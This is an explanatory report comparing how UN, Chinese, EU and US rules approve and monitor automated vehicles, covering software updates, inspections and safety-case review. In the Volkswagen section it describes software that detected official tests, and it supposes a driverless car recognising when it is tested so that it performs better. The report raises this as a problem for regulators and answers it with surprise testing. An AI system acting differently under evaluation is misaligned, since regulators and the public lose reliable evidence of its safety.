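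When a manufacturer changes an approved vehicle, UN regulations generally require it to notify the authority that approved the vehicle type. If the change is unlikely to make the vehicle less safe, the authority revises the file. If the change calls for more inspections or tests, the authority has to extend the approval. A large enough change needs a new approval. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has such provisions.

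### Guidance and the second phase

The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a non-binding guidance document for both texts in September 2026. Experts revised it again in November, and final adoption is planned for March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The guidance gives manufacturers considerable freedom to interpret the "competent and careful" driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal for this passage, under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and could base its approach on either a reference driver or desirable behaviour. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with different reference drivers, and one could treat a crash as unavoidable while the other would have to prevent it.

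The European Commission also suggested that manufacturers should analyse every reportable occurrence, but should not have to carry out every corrective action they identify before closing the case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). This is sensible if a repair would create a bigger problem elsewhere, but it means that an authority can't treat a closed case as proof of a repair.

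Governments are already planning amendments. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked in November for a mandate for a second phase of work. This guide is unofficial, and its compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. GlobalAutoRegs reports that there should be at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. The first meeting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

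The list of work items includes "system updates and thresholds", so governments have apparently not settled how large a software change must be to trigger a new assessment. It also includes *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A safety case that analyses perception, planning and control separately would have to take a different form, because an end-to-end system is not divided into those parts.

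Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Until governments fix this, two authorities could read the same safety case and check different things.

The European Commission is studying measures that might give early warning of danger in service. It tested several on the SHRP2 recordings of American volunteers, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time.

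Such a measure could still raise far too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100 miles of normal driving, it would raise about 5,300 false alarms for every crash, at the American rate of one reported crash in 530,000 miles. An authority could use the measure to compare releases over millions of miles, but not to decide which individual events to investigate.

### China's mandatory standard

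China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains that GB 44721-2026 turns a recommended standard from 2024 into a legal condition for market access. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system needs no such person within its operating domain. It excludes automated parking. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

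GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a Chinese representative telling the UN working party that China's rules build on the draft of GTR 26 but add more detail. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. It must turn on its hazard lights, and the system must stay off until someone restarts the car. A tester can turn each of these requirements into a pass criterion, which is much harder to do with "free from unreasonable risk". The rules also provide for third-party confirmatory tests, so the authorities don't depend entirely on the manufacturer's results.

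A second mandatory standard, on obeying traffic rules, was still a draft in September 2026. The unofficial guide to Chinese standards links it to a proposed revision of the road traffic law. Under that revision, a car would have to pass a traffic-rule test at a qualified institution when its manufacturer applies for permission to produce it.

China's test is close to a pure fixed-test model, which suits traffic law, where much of the correct behaviour is already written down. But a test at first approval covers only the software version tested. Waymo's cars became worse at waiting for school buses after a later software release. China's test would catch a regression like that only if the country's rules on updates also required manufacturers to repeat the test.

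### The European Union's target

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs type approval for fully automated vehicles. Approval authorities, or the laboratories they appoint, assess each system against the technical specifications. An amendment (European Union, 2026) adds separate specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody inside. The European Commission (2025) has also issued a document to help interpret the regulation.

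Unlike the UN rules, the 2022 regulation gives an indicative numerical criterion for bringing a system to market. The figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost seven years for a thousand shuttles running 12 hours a day. Nobody can do that before approval, so even with a numerical target, manufacturers still have to argue from simulation, track tests and records of similar vehicles.

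The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it. If each manufacturer chooses its own criterion, the authority has to judge that criterion as well as the evidence for meeting it.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and force a recall. The law requires these standards to be objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. There is no federal standard yet for how well an automated system must drive.

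GTR 26 does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a new global regulation, and must give written reasons if it can't. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law, but they expect it to influence American regulators and companies.

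For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026, and the public can comment on the proposed topics for a year. The topics include safety cases, testing methods, remote assistance, roadworks, and monitoring and maintenance after deployment. The agency plans to release drafts chapter by chapter. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

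| | Who decides before sale | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Audit of safety management, credible tests, safety case | Objection period ends in late January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Assessment against technical specifications | In force, amended in 2026 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Government, as a condition of market access | Detailed requirements, safety assurance, third-party tests | Applies to new types from July 2027 |
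| United States | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's declaration that the vehicle meets general safety standards | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

### One update under Regulation 156

The United Nations' *UN R156* sets out how manufacturers must handle software updates, and the European Union has made it part of its own type approval. The regulation requires applicants to hold a certificate showing that an authority has checked their procedures for managing updates.

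Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles and has retrained their camera network to recognise scooters better. The update goes through five steps:

1. The company identifies the software. It records the old and new version of every program involved, and the hardware they run on. Software that matters for an approval also has an official number, the *RXSWIN*, in which the X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned.
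2. It finds the vehicles that will get the update and checks that their configurations are compatible. An older shuttle may have a different camera.
3. It assesses the impact. Engineers must determine whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or disturbs another system that depends on the changed one.
4. If the update affects the approval, the company goes to the authority, which decides whether to extend it. If not, the company documents its reasons and proceeds.
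5. It installs the update safely. The shuttle checks that the software is genuine, has enough power to finish, and either returns to the old version or enters a safe state if the installation fails.

The manufacturer carries out the third step, which largely determines how much scrutiny the update gets. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to look for dependencies like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault, where a new prediction method interfered with an older feature. Such dependencies are much harder to find after a neural network is retrained.

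A UN paper on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats any retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. The Netherlands has proposed a lighter approach, in which authorities would audit how a company manages its AI without having to re-approve each updated model. The case for this is partly practical, because if every release needed an extension that took eight weeks, a company releasing every six weeks would fall further behind each time, and urgent repairs would wait in the same queue. But the proposal would remove an outside check on the kind of change whose effects are hardest to predict.

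Under the original text of Regulation 156, a manufacturer must change the official software number only when an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or a new approval. Two shuttles with the same number may therefore be running different releases, so an inspector who needs to know which one was in control has to find the actual version. The UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

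Responsibility can also be split between authorities. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's procedures and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026) describes the suggested remedy, which is to have a single authority do both. Industry groups replied that a company with approvals in several countries would then need two or three certificates for the same procedures.

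### Inspecting vehicles as they age

A type approval covers a vehicle type, so it is little evidence of the condition of an individual shuttle after five years on the road. Countries check individual vehicles through periodic inspections, which traditionally cover parts such as brakes, tyres and lights. IAMTS's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles During their Operational Lifetime* (2023) argues for extending these checks to automated vehicles, so that weaknesses in their systems don't undo the expected safety gains.

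Sensors are the obvious addition to a vehicle inspection. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears 1.7 metres to the side, about half the width of a lane. The car may then calculate that a stopped lorry is in the next lane. An inspector could check for this with a target board at a known position, but at 20 metres the error is only 35 centimetres, so the station would need accurate floor markings.

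According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group on inspections is discussing how to inspect automated vehicles and is close to finishing a proposal for electronic checks, in which the inspector connects a diagnostic device to the vehicle. Such a device could read fault codes and software versions, but it can't show that the vehicle drives well, and it wouldn't detect a sensor that has drifted without triggering a fault code.

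An inspection station cannot repeat a suite of 13,000 scenarios, and it does not need to, because an old car runs the same software as a new one. The station should test what wear can change. A short exemplar mission in a fenced yard would test much of this by having the car pull away, stop for a mannequin, steer round a cone and park at the kerb. If a car stopped two metres from the mannequin when new and now stops half a metre away, it needs attention even if the test only requires it to stop before touching the mannequin.

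EU law requires taxis to have an inspection every year, but a driverless taxi that covers 200 miles a day drives 73,000 miles in that time, several times as much as most private cars. It would make more sense to set the inspection interval by mileage.

### Licences that grow with the evidence

Military rules are stricter about changes. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires software regression tests, automated where feasible, after any change that follows the initial operational test. Regulation 156, by contrast, lets a manufacturer decide first whether a change matters. Testing every change is easier to sustain for a weapon that is updated occasionally than for a taxi fleet that is updated eight or nine times a year. Programme managers should check for a later version of the directive before relying on this wording.

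In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses also proposed replacing the single decision to certify with licensing somewhat like that used for people. A system would begin with limited tasks under supervision and gain more freedom as evidence accumulated from analysis, simulation, trials and service.

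Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) proposed a related idea in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. Their certificate is a list of permitted pairs of use and context, such as "cross a street" and "in daylight, at a signal". Regulators and developers would revise the list throughout the system's life as they learned more. After a failure at night, they could remove the night-time pairs and keep the others.

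Supervision makes the early stages easier to justify. The delivery robot is allowed to misjudge at most one dangerous encounter in 8,000, and demonstrating this takes about 24,000 encounters without a mistake. If a remote supervisor catches nine mistakes in ten, the robot itself may misjudge one in 800, and 2,400 encounters without a mistake are enough for a supervised licence. The robot can then collect the remaining evidence while working under supervision.

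That calculation depends on how reliably the supervisor catches mistakes, so the supervisor needs testing too. If the company stages 29 mistakes and the supervisor catches them all, it can claim a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Nobody should assume such a rate without testing, because people in this role can make mistakes, as a Waymo assistant did by answering "No" to a car's query about a school bus.

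Updates pose the same problem for both proposals. The robot will never progress beyond supervised crossings in daylight if each new release cancels every licence, but keeping every licence gives a new version the freedom granted to an old one on the basis of its performance. A reasonable compromise is to keep a licence when the regression tests for that use and context show no new failures, and to bring back the supervisor for the first few thousand encounters.

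### Volkswagen and the problem of known tests

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

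A driverless car could use its cameras, map and satellite position to recognise when it is being tested. Even without any intent to defraud, a developer who spends years tuning a car to published tests can end up with results that overstate how well it drives.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which critics often cite against fixed tests, counts nearly as much against safety cases, because a company that hides software from a laboratory can also leave it out of the documents it gives an auditor. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for automated driving would be for an authority to take a car from the fleet without warning and test it in situations the manufacturer has not seen.

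GTR 26 allows something like this through its confirmatory tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers in the United States, complained to NHTSA that the regulation doesn't define the scenarios precisely, and suggested that an audit of the manufacturer's own tests might be enough instead. A company can't prepare fairly without knowing the rules for choosing scenarios and judging results, but testers could keep the exact speeds and distances secret until the day of the test, as with the hospital robot's ward rounds.

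### Who judges a safety case?

Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the UN rules' comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. The carmakers' alliance made the same objection and asked for measurable performance in defined scenarios. It also considers an absolute ban on causing collisions unachievable, since sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably.

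The drafters could reply that any number they chose now would be partly arbitrary and that a published list of scenarios would soon be out of date. The alliance partly concedes this by calling a measurable human benchmark "an active area of research". Meanwhile, an authority could ask every applicant to test its software against one common reference driver as well as the applicant's own. This would make results comparable, and applicants could still argue that another model is better.

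The two groups disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, similarly asks whether competent and independent auditors have passed the applicant's safety case. The alliance would accept reviewers from inside the company if they are organisationally separate from the developers. It opposes government review before deployment, partly because it believes no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth expected under GTR 26.

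The shortage of skilled assessors is a serious objection. An assessor who can't tell whether 24,000 simulated encounters are representative will only check that the document is complete. But the alliance's alternative, in which NHTSA would audit the documents and concentrate on monitoring after deployment, needs the same skills and delays the examination until the public is already sharing the road with the vehicles. Internal reviewers know the system best, but the management that pays them also sets the release date.

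A safety case also depends on the company admitting what it doesn't know. The alliance warns that American courts could force companies to hand over these documents after a crash, and it wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in litigation. The concern is plausible, because an engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read the analysis may not mention that the simulator isn't valid in fog. But full secrecy would deprive injured people of evidence. A narrower rule could protect a company only if it disclosed the weakness to the regulator before the accident.

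The alliance also objects that detailed documents can "freeze specifications" and slow down the updates that make vehicles safer. Delaying a small repair this way could do real harm. The best answer is probably to link each claim in the safety case to the tests that support it, so that an update reopens only the claims it affects. This works for a change to the braking software, but it helps little after retraining a camera network, which reopens nearly all the claims.

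### Leaving the verdict to the road

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules as a beginning. Its advocacy director wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the "true test of these systems will come from operational experience" and that regulators should change the rules as evidence accumulates.

For a fleet as large as Waymo's, monitoring can show quickly whether injuries are rising. A newcomer has far less data. Suppose a company has 100 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year. At the human rate in the RAND figures, they would have about three reported injuries in the first year. If the authority opened an investigation at seven injuries, it would have only a 4% chance of wrongly investigating a fleet as safe as human drivers, but a 58% chance of missing one twice as dangerous. New companies therefore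 need the most evidence before they start, especially since regulators know so little about their systems.

Even this weak check requires knowing how far the cars have driven. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, whether a system was outside its operating domain, and whether a remote worker was involved. The alliance asks that any new reporting match NHTSA's existing order as closely as possible, and objects that the UN threshold of "medical attention" could cover buying a bandage at a pharmacy. That objection is fair, but rules that copied the existing order would still omit mileage.
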